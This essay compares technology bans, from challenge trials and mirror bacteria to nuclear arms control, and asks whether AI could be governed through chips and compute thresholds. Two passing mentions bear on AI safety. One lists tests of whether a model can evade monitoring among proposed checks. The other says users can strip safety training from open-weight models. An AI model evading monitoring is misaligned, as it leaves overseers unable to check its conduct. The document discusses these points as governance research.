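AI Impacts chose to study human challenge trials, solar geoengineering and nuclear power, all civilian technologies, because so much value was at stake. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or drug. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. Solar geoengineering means reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, for example by spraying particles high into the atmosphere. AI Impacts puts its possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and its cost at a thousandth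 of that, but climate scientists and campaigners prevented even small experiments for years.

Nuclear power had the most money behind it. In 1973 American officials expected it to supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied only about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. AI Impacts estimates that safety rules multiplied the cost of building a plant by ten. Engineers usually learn to build something more cheaply by building more of it, so when high costs discouraged new orders, they had fewer chances to bring costs down. Other explanations for the high costs are possible and compatible with this one.

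AI Impacts suggests that this caution comes partly from how people judge regulators. People blame an ethics board when a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but not when people die because it refused a useful one. The board therefore has good reason to refuse a trial even when approving it would save more lives.

These are among the best examples of restraint in the face of a large benefit, and they may also be examples of bad policy. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that resistance to covid challenge trials led to between 100,000 and a million lives lost, and that resistance to nuclear power leads to between 1,000 and 10,000 lives lost a year. If those rough estimates are even nearly right, the restrictions show that a technology can be held back, but they make it harder to decide whether it should be, because a ban may succeed against the wrong technology.

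### When restrictions hold

Sandberg concludes from his survey of cases that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, when few people or none want it, and when one authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the rewards are great, and when many regulators, developers and customers are involved.

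Demand explains much of the table. Restrictions on things few people wanted, such as blinding lasers and weather weapons, have held. But restrictions on nuclear power and recombinant DNA also held for a time, though demand for both was high. Power companies needed a licence for a conspicuous building, and biologists needed the goodwill of their colleagues and funders. Users of encryption needed neither. A restriction can therefore survive strong demand if the people who want the technology can't get it without someone's permission.

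Sometimes a government can create that point of permission. In 2006 the United States restricted online gambling by stopping American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Supervising the banks was much easier than pursuing millions of players. Players could still find ways around the law, but Sandberg thinks it prevented a large American market from growing.

Scharre and Lamberth focus on agreements between states and put more weight on the wording. They think states need a simple rule that everybody understands, such as "no gas". In the early twentieth century, governments allowed submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others, and once war came, commanders widened the range of targets until the limits had no effect. Complicated rules have worked better in peacetime and between only two countries, as in the American and Soviet missile treaties.

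States must also be able to comply and to see whether others are complying, and enough of the countries that matter must join. Scharre and Lamberth find that a ban's legal status makes little or no difference to its success. States have broken many binding treaties in wartime, but the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, has restricted sales of materials for chemical and biological weapons since 1985 without a binding treaty.

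AI Impacts puts more weight on norms about what is shameful, especially where enforceable rules back them up. A drug company that secretly infected volunteers would lose its standing with doctors as well as its licence. Disasters help create such norms, and opponents of nuclear power still cite the 2011 Fukushima accident. Norms also differ between countries, with reactor building far more acceptable in France than in Italy.

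These lists have an obvious weakness. Each author derived the conditions from past cases, and with so many conditions and so few cases, one can explain nearly any outcome afterwards. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whose work Scharre and Lamberth build on, names eight factors that influence a weapons ban, and another scholar, Sean Watts, names six that influence weapons regulation. They agree that the most important factor is states' resistance to giving up a weapon that works. The conditions help identify bans that will probably fail, but they can't be used to calculate a ban's chance of success.

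### Unbuilt technologies and temptations that never existed

Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint has happened because they remember the weapons that armies built and the treaties that failed, while unbuilt technologies get little notice and sometimes leave no record. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive dust as a weapon, and a Soviet computer network called OGAS that might have become an early internet. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

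Historians' judgement can also be biased. Maas finds that in a few cases officials stopped projects because of risks, treaty commitments, public pressure or their country's reputation. But when a government drops a project, people may assume, sometimes correctly, that the project could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to finish it.

A restriction may need little law to work. According to Maas, inventors and investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

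The opposite worry is that many of these technologies were never tempting. If a nuclear-powered aircraft would have been expensive and dangerous to its own crew, dropping it required little restraint. A list that mixes such projects with real sacrifices makes restraint look easier than it is. AI Impacts tries to deal with this in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by counting only cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would have fallen on others.

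Even AI Impacts' three chosen cases don't clearly pass. Society would have gained enormously from earlier covid vaccines, but it's unclear how much more money Pfizer or Moderna would have made by selling them two months sooner. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been cleaner air, which a power company can't charge for. AI Impacts considers this gap between public benefit and company profit the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Geoengineering would also act within months or years, and the costs of warming are not yet very high, so a government loses little by waiting.

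The two errors push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. It helps to look for evidence that someone was tempted to develop the technology, such as money spent, a prototype, or a rival who went ahead. Among Maas's cases, this evidence is strongest for the nuclear weapons programmes that governments began and then abandoned. It also exists for biological weapons, which the Soviet Union evidently thought worth pursuing, but is less clear for blinding lasers.

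### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a feasible ban may come at the wrong time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, pointed out that people can change a technology most easily when it is new, before they know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and change is expensive. Writers on technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. On the political side, Sandberg writes that interest groups usually drive attempts at restriction, and that the people affected by a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most.

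Encryption shows the difficulty of prohibiting a technology late, since the American government was defending its controls just as online shopping made strong codes indispensable. The Hague peace conference of 1899 shows the difficulty of acting early, because the delegates correctly guessed that poison gas and attacks from the air would cause trouble but got the details wrong. They banned shells that spread gas, so Germany released it from canisters in the First World War. They also failed to see how hard it would be to defend a city against aircraft.

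Scharre and Lamberth suggest writing early bans around a weapon's purpose instead of its technical details. The laser protocol, for example, forbids lasers intended to blind people permanently and leaves other lasers alone. This approach works less well when the danger comes from accidents, because a careless scientist has no harmful purpose to forbid.

A temporary pause can give people time to learn about a danger. In January 2012, bird flu researchers agreed to stop certain experiments for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year while they and their governments argued over the risks. But people can learn during a pause only if they can study the danger without doing the banned work. Opponents of geoengineering experiments have said that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but that is partly because opponents stopped the experiments.

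The dilemma causes the least trouble when scientists can foresee a technology's harm before anyone builds it, as physicists could with the bomb. Some biologists believe they have found another such case.

### Mirror bacteria, a ban in progress

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things mostly use only one. Their proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and their DNA twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. None exists, but Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded a $3 million grant to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells".

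In December 2024 some of the recipients joined a warning against their own project. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article by 38 researchers, argued that immune systems recognise invading bacteria by the shapes of their molecules and might fail to recognise reversed ones. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might also fail to kill mirror bacteria, which could then spread through soil, animals and people. The researchers concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that the dangers are not extraordinary, according to *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), the announcement of the article by JCVI, a research institute.

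Judged by demand alone, mirror bacteria look like a good candidate for a ban. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, observes that nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, whereas mirror bacteria appear to lack substantial benefits. Individual mirror molecules are useful, because the body breaks them down slowly and drugs made from them could last longer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General, rates the risks of such molecules as low. A ban could therefore forbid the organism and leave most of the useful chemistry legal.

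Sandberg's other conditions are missing. In the RAND study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) note that the materials and skills are spread around the world and that there are few reliable early warning signs. Some scientists may reject the warnings or believe they can contain the organism, and a government may mistake the organism for a controllable weapon. Containment might also become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, so a rule that officials tighten as evidence comes in would give little protection.

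Suppose 50 laboratories become able to make a mirror bacterium, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds within 30 years is about 78 per cent (1 − 0.999^1500). With five such laboratories it would be about 14 per cent. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many laboratories get close, which is an argument for stopping the work a step or two before the organism itself.

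Scientists disagree about where that step is. The WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some want to forbid mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, so a mirror version would take a laboratory much closer to a living mirror cell. Mirror ribosomes could also make mirror proteins for medicine, so banning them would give up more benefits than banning the organism. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* recommends control at a different point, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

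Several official bodies have taken up the warning but done little to enforce it. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* that he was disappointed not to see an immediate one. In 2026 the American nonprofit NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly declared that such organisms should never be created, according to the biosecurity newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026). The declaration has no legal force, but it may still matter because it brought Chinese and American specialists together.

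The United States adopted the firmest of these measures on 20 July 2026. The policy (United States Government, 2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, and a footnote to the definition includes the creation of mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The policy does not restrict most purely computational research, and the government admits it would need further legislation to stop privately funded work.

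BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and that experts thought success was 10 to 30 years away. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described a possible way to detect one. A detector could help inspectors catch violators, but if Kalra and colleagues are right, it might only confirm that the ban had failed.

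Kalra and colleagues therefore recommend that the United States promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. Countries often start weapons programmes because a rival has one, but an American mirror-life programme would protect nobody, since anything that escaped from its laboratories would threaten Americans first.

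## Whether AI has a chokepoint that could be controlled

Mirror bacteria would be hard to control because the materials and skills for making them exist all over the world. Developers of the most capable AI models, by contrast, depend on specialised chips that only a few companies can produce. If those chips are a chokepoint, governments could perhaps control AI as they control bomb material, by counting the chips and inspecting the places that use them.

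An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set the weights by pretraining, in which thousands of chips process huge amounts of text, and then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They measure the computing power used, or compute, in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. The finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, though running the model also takes chips.

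### The nuclear comparison, part by part

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. These researchers broadly agree that both technologies are dual-use, grew out of scientific breakthroughs, and may shift the balance of power and endanger the whole world. The differences between the two technologies matter more for anyone who wants to control AI.

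| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Visibility | Material leaves traces that inspectors can detect | Large sites are conspicuous; single chips are not |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | A finished model costs almost nothing to copy |
| Builders | Governments | Mostly companies |
| Sign of harmful use | Level of enrichment | None; one model can do both kinds of work |
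| Value of an old version | Very high | Depends on how good rival models are |

Bomb materials give off measurable signatures, and inspectors can detect even the tiniest traces of them, as Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. A chip in a warehouse gives off nothing comparable. A building that holds 100,000 chips is easier to find because it uses as much electricity as a small city, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

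Inspectors can also measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and enrichment to 93 per cent is itself a warning sign. AI has no equivalent measurement. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They are right that nobody can separate peaceful from harmful uses of AI with a line like the one in nuclear technology, but they exaggerate how clear the nuclear line is. They say that reprocessing plutonium has no peaceful purpose, though several countries have used it to make new reactor fuel.

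Governments built every nuclear weapon, whereas companies build nearly all leading AI models. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models produced by companies in 2023 and two by governments. They see this as an obstacle to control, because no government has a monopoly on the chips or the expertise. But companies have offices, shareholders and lawyers, and Sandberg's survey of bans suggests that such organisations are easier to restrain than individuals. There are also few companies at the top. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five that have been able to spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model now costs.

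Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz reject the nuclear model altogether in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that an export cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them, and that AI has no such input. They accept that compute comes closest, but they expect Chinese companies to eventually learn to make advanced chips, and they cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China.

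Control over nuclear technology was also temporary in some places. Iran, for example, learned to build its own centrifuges, though it took years. Kahn and Horowitz say that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up; their objection is to the hope of locking a technology down completely. Their argument is therefore strong against attempts to eliminate a technology permanently, but much weaker against attempts to delay it.

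They also argue that an AI system is useful in proportion to how well it performs, whereas even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. This makes it hard to decide which models a ban should cover. It also makes a short delay useful, because a government whose AI is two years behind its rival's is at a disadvantage, while a thirty-year-old bomb design still deters attack. Delay is less useful against misuse by individuals. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would be just as dangerous ten years later unless defences had improved, however far the newest models had advanced.

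Hatz responds to critics of the nuclear analogy that it doesn't depend on close similarity. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people recognize policies that won't work for AI, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't show that nuclear-style controls would work. Most of the works in the review that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limitations.

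Sastry and colleagues (2024) concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that releasing a model's weights has no nuclear parallel. They argue that governments can still apply the nuclear approach of controlling an input, because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects that few companies make. Baker (2023) thinks inspectors could reduce the difficulty of verifying an AI agreement to a level that nuclear inspectors have already handled, if they focus on chips and develop their methods in advance.

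### Following a chip from the factory

The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch manufacturer, ASML. The American company Nvidia dominates chip design. This supply chain is a narrower chokepoint than the one for nuclear weapons, since many countries mine uranium and several run enrichment plants. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, mainly to preserve its lead. Klyman and Piliero complain that Nvidia has repeatedly found ways around the rules.

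In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter system with a "pause button" that would let governments stop anyone from training a model above an agreed limit. A worldwide register would record each chip when it left the factory and track it through later sales. The seller would check the buyer's identity, as banks do with new customers, and the seller's government would grant or refuse an export licence. Officials would periodically check that the chip was still where its owner said.

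Governments would also have to decide which data centres to watch. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposals often mention sites that can perform 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard model of 2024. That threshold seems far too high. If training uses a third of a site's full speed, a site just below the threshold could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks (10^26 / (3.3 × 10^19) is 3 million seconds). For that run to take about a year at an unregistered site, governments would have to register every site with about 10,000 chips or more.

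An inspector could check the hardware fairly well by counting the chips, comparing serial numbers with the register, and seeing whether the electricity bill and computing logs matched what the operator had declared. The inspector would learn much less about what the chips were calculating, because the same chips can train a new model, run an old one or forecast the weather.

Suppose the register lists 100,000 H100 chips at a site and the inspector counts 99,000. The missing chips may have failed and been thrown away. But if they went to a hidden site and ran at a third of full speed, they could do about 10^25 operations in a year of training, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk". A 1 per cent error could therefore hide a large training run, much as it can hide a bomb's worth of plutonium at a reprocessing plant. The hidden site would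 use only about 1.4 megawatts, so it would be much harder to find than the original one.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would also build limits into the chips. With offline licensing, for example, a chip would stop working unless its owner regularly obtained a new digital licence. Other chips might connect only in fixed groups too small to train a leading model. The researchers accept that some of these methods are not ready, especially those that require new hardware, and chips already in use would lack them.

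Inspectors would need access inside companies to find out what a training run was for. Dario Amodei has proposed that independent assessors work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). These assessors could learn far more than inspectors who count chips, but they would also see trade secrets, as Bill Joy expected inspectors of commercial laboratories would.

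Monitoring only the best-known AI companies would miss most of the hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Cloud providers and ordinary businesses own much of the rest, and their chips could train a dangerous model even though they have no plans to build one.

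### Why a fixed compute threshold leaks

The simplest rule would forbid, or require a licence for, any training run above a fixed number of operations. Officials can state such a limit exactly and apply it before a model exists. But the limit becomes less effective as developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in one year and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes two lower figures, an estimate of about three times a year and a 2025 guess by Amodei of about four. The table shows how quickly the compute needed to train the same model falls at two of these rates, assuming each H100 does 10^22 operations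 a year.

| Years later | Operations, sixfold gain | Chips for a year-long run | Operations, threefold gain | Chips for a year-long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10,000 | 10^26 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,700 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 280 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 46 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 370 |

After two years at the faster rate, a developer could train the model with 280 chips in an ordinary office building. The computing power sold each quarter is also growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (October 2026). If both trends hold, the chips sold in any quarter could train 15 times as many models of a given ability as those sold a year earlier (2.5 × 6).

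The compute threshold of 10^26 already misses many leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that. Some of these models advanced the state of the art, and many needed far less than 10^26, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

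Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, concluded that a limit of 10^26 FLOPs would miss some capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that the company has recommended 10^25 since June. At a sixfold yearly gain, that tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress. Anthropic has some interest in where the limit is set, though McCandlish thinks the lower one may affect his company more than most of its rivals.

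On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. One such plan would publish every advance in algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors were watching all the sites large enough to use them. If smaller sites are enough, publication would help cheats. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that Anthropic had described most of its models, but not all, so the strongest may have used more compute. He guessed that matching Claude Fable 5, one of the company's best models of 2026, would still take about 10^26 operations, even with newer methods. The crucial unknown is how much compute the dangerous abilities need.

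A regulator could keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise it regularly and lower it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. The European Commission can already update the AI Act's thresholds without a full vote of the European Parliament. To keep up with a sixfold yearly gain, though, a regulator would have to lower the limit by about 14 per cent every month. Within two or three years the rule would cover many universities and ordinary companies, and inspectors would have many more sites to visit.

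### Measuring something other than compute

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A more efficient algorithm lowers the loss for the same compute, so a limit on loss would cover some improvements that a limit on compute misses.

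Kaplan welcomed the proposal but pointed out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index of general ability that Anthropic uses internally. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule that banned models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* adds that the measure varies with the test data and with how a company splits text into pieces, which makes it hard to compare models from different companies.

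Kaplan would instead combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside companies. This combination would be much harder to fool than a single number. But most of these checks need more cooperation from the developer than counting chips does, and a secret project would offer none. Some also apply only once the model exists, when thieves could already steal it.

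### Models that anyone can copy

Controls on training lose much of their effect when a developer releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are published. People can then download the model and do whatever they like with it, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove its safety features with a little more training. An open-weight model is like a bomb design that comes with its own supply of plutonium, except that users still need chips to run it.

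The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Closed models may have reached those scores earlier in private, so the true lag is probably longer.

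How far open models lag depends on what people measure. Epoch AI found in October that they trailed by six or seven months in cyber capabilities, which matter more for misuse than general scores. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, but only four to six on tests with public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret tests are probably the better guide.

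Whichever figure is right, the delay is short by nuclear standards. If a closed model becomes able to help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, and the present pattern holds, anyone will be able to download a model with similar ability within about a year. That year helps if software companies use it to fix flaws in their products, but a prohibition that stopped only closed models would not protect anyone for long.

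Keeping weights secret is harder still. Hatz summarises Toby Ord's argument that even security as strict as that of Los Alamos, where Soviet spies stole bomb secrets, would leave rival AI teams close behind. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains its most sensitive models on isolated computers to make the weights harder to steal. A rival can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz judges that distillation clearly contributed to the Chinese model Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, but explains only part of its quality.

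### What chips still limit

A copied model is not much use without the hardware to run it. The weights of Kimi K3, at about 1.56 terabytes, fit on an ordinary portable drive, but the recommended set-up for running it needs 64 or more specialised chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article on a Mozilla study. Mozilla calls such models open but not runnable by most people who have them. On a common index, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

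Controlling chips limits how many people can use a powerful model, and how heavily, even after its weights are public. This protects much better against mass use than against a single crime, because a small group could rent the chips for a few days. A cloud company that checked its customers might notice, but many such groups would look like any other business.

Chips also limit what whole countries can do. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Kahn and Horowitz may be right that Chinese companies will catch up eventually, but those companies had not done so 17 months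 after the article appeared.

Despite a shortage of chips, a Chinese company made a model only about three months behind the best closed ones. This was possible because training one model takes only a small part of a leading company's compute, and most of the rest goes to experiments and serving customers. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), a researcher at Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 operations would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" because the company needed them for other work. A shortage of chips seems to limit a country's experiments and the number of users it can serve more than the quality of its best model.

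A cap on the size of single training runs would leave a company free to run thousands of smaller experiments, which produce more efficient algorithms that undermine the cap. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of this research, even if training runs grow very little. A limit on the total number of chips a company may use would slow the research as well, because the AI systems doing it need chips to run. But it would also reduce ordinary services for customers, so it would be much less selective.

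### Closer to uranium or to encryption

American controls on encryption failed because people could copy the code freely, so it matters whether an AI restriction depends on a physical object or on information. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that effective controls have mostly focused on physical things. Vermeer notes that even for nuclear weapons, secrecy about the science was necessary but imperfect, and leaks could not be undone.

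| Restriction | Closer parallel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chipmaking machines | Fissile material | Other countries may learn to build them |
| Export controls on advanced chips | Fissile material | Smuggling, and rented access abroad |
| Registration and inspection of large data centres | Fissile material | Smaller sites become sufficient |
| Limits on compute per training run | Mixed | Algorithms improve |
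| Secrecy about weights and algorithms | Nuclear secrets | One leak cannot be undone |
| Bans on sharing published weights | Encryption | Anyone can copy the file |

Export controls on chipmaking machines are the best match for nuclear controls. The machines are large, one company makes the most important ones, and they can't be downloaded like software. Chips are a weaker match because factories make them in enormous numbers. But chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect, because they wear out and fall behind newer ones, while plutonium stays usable for thousands of years. A country that smuggled in chips would have to keep smuggling to keep up.

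Vermeer thinks something like the IAEA might suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to develop and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, he warns against repeating the encryption controls. The same AI ability can move from the first category to the second. If it takes 10,000 chips to produce, inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding the site, but once a few hundred chips are enough or someone has published the weights, the ability is almost as hard to contain as software.

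Vermeer also warns against policies that set national security against economic strength, as the encryption controls did when they cost American software companies sales abroad. Chip controls create a similar conflict, since Nvidia loses customers and the buyers have more reason to develop their own chips. But the possible harm from AI is larger than it was from encryption, so a government might reasonably accept a larger economic loss to prevent it.

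A ban on publishing dangerous weights need not fail as the encryption controls did. Companies choose whether to release a model, and a government can forbid the release or require tests beforehand, although American courts might treat weights as protected speech, as one court did with source code. The rule would have to take effect before the first release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. An American rule alone would also not cover the strongest open-weight models, which Chinese companies publish.

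## Whether the leading powers would bind themselves

A limit on the most capable AI would have to bind the United States and China, because their companies build nearly all of it. The nuclear regime has never bound its leading powers so tightly. It slowed horizontal proliferation, the spread of weapons to new states, but left the five recognised nuclear powers free to make as many bombs as they liked. The world's stock grew through vertical proliferation, the growth of arsenals in states that already have them, and reached about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, almost two decades after the NPT opened for signature.

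Most countries that joined the NPT agreed not to acquire a weapon they did not have, whereas a government that capped its own AI companies would give up something it already has or expects to have before its rivals. Attempts by nuclear powers, or their scientists, to restrain themselves are better precedents for such a cap.

### Secrecy and the Baruch Plan

In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, because he feared that Nazi Germany would use it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. By 1940 American physicists were holding back results, including the finding that very pure graphite works well in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, concluded that graphite was useless and turned to heavy water, which was much scarcer. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission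 had disappeared from the journals, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

Hatz cites a 2015 study by Katja Grace that credits Szilard with limited or ambiguous success at best. In any case, Szilard was trying to keep the bomb from Germany, not from everyone. In August 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support research on the chain reaction.

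The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed restraining the United States as well as other countries. It rejected a ban policed by inspectors, and not only for technical reasons. It found a "fatal defect" in such plans because they took too little account of rivalry between nations (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, 2024). It proposed instead that an international authority control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants itself. This would have made inspection easier, because any enrichment plant outside the authority's control would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what each government's plants were for.

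According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, this version relied more on openness and Soviet cooperation than on punishment. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch added swift penalties that no government could veto. On 14 June 1946, he told the UN's new atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) describes the plan introduced in that speech as revolutionary.

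The two sides disagreed most about the order of events. Baruch wanted international control in place before the United States gave up its bombs. Five days after his proposal, the Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss control afterwards. Baruch's order was dangerous for the Soviet Union, because foreign inspectors would have mapped its industry while only the Americans had the bomb. The Soviet order was dangerous for the United States, because the Americans would have destroyed their bombs with no way of checking whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The talks continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

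Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study this period for lessons about later technologies. In Hatz's summary, they attribute the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Other researchers stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. Better diplomacy might have helped a little, but within weeks of Hiroshima Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he was unlikely to stop it in return for a promise.

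Zaidi and Dafoe also find it somewhat encouraging that governments adopted such a radical idea as official policy. Governments did so because the technology was extremely disruptive and international politics was already in upheaval. Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger. Supporters of limits on AI would have to persuade governments before a comparable disaster, or wait until one happened.

### Tests, missiles and warheads

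After 1949 the nuclear powers stopped trying to abolish the bomb and negotiated smaller limits. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but underground explosions can look like earthquakes, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The Americans asked for seven and the Soviets offered three. The 1963 treaty therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests without inspections. Each country then carried out more tests underground than it had in total before the treaty.

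The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would have closed that gap, but it has never taken effect. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The five recognised powers nevertheless stopped their test explosions in the 1990s. That restraint may not last. The draft text of the NPT's 2026 review conference still mentioned the risk that Russia, China and the United States would resume testing, according to an analyst quoted in Geo News's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

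The first American and Soviet agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries put several warheads on a single missile and their arsenals kept growing. Later treaties also limited warheads. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

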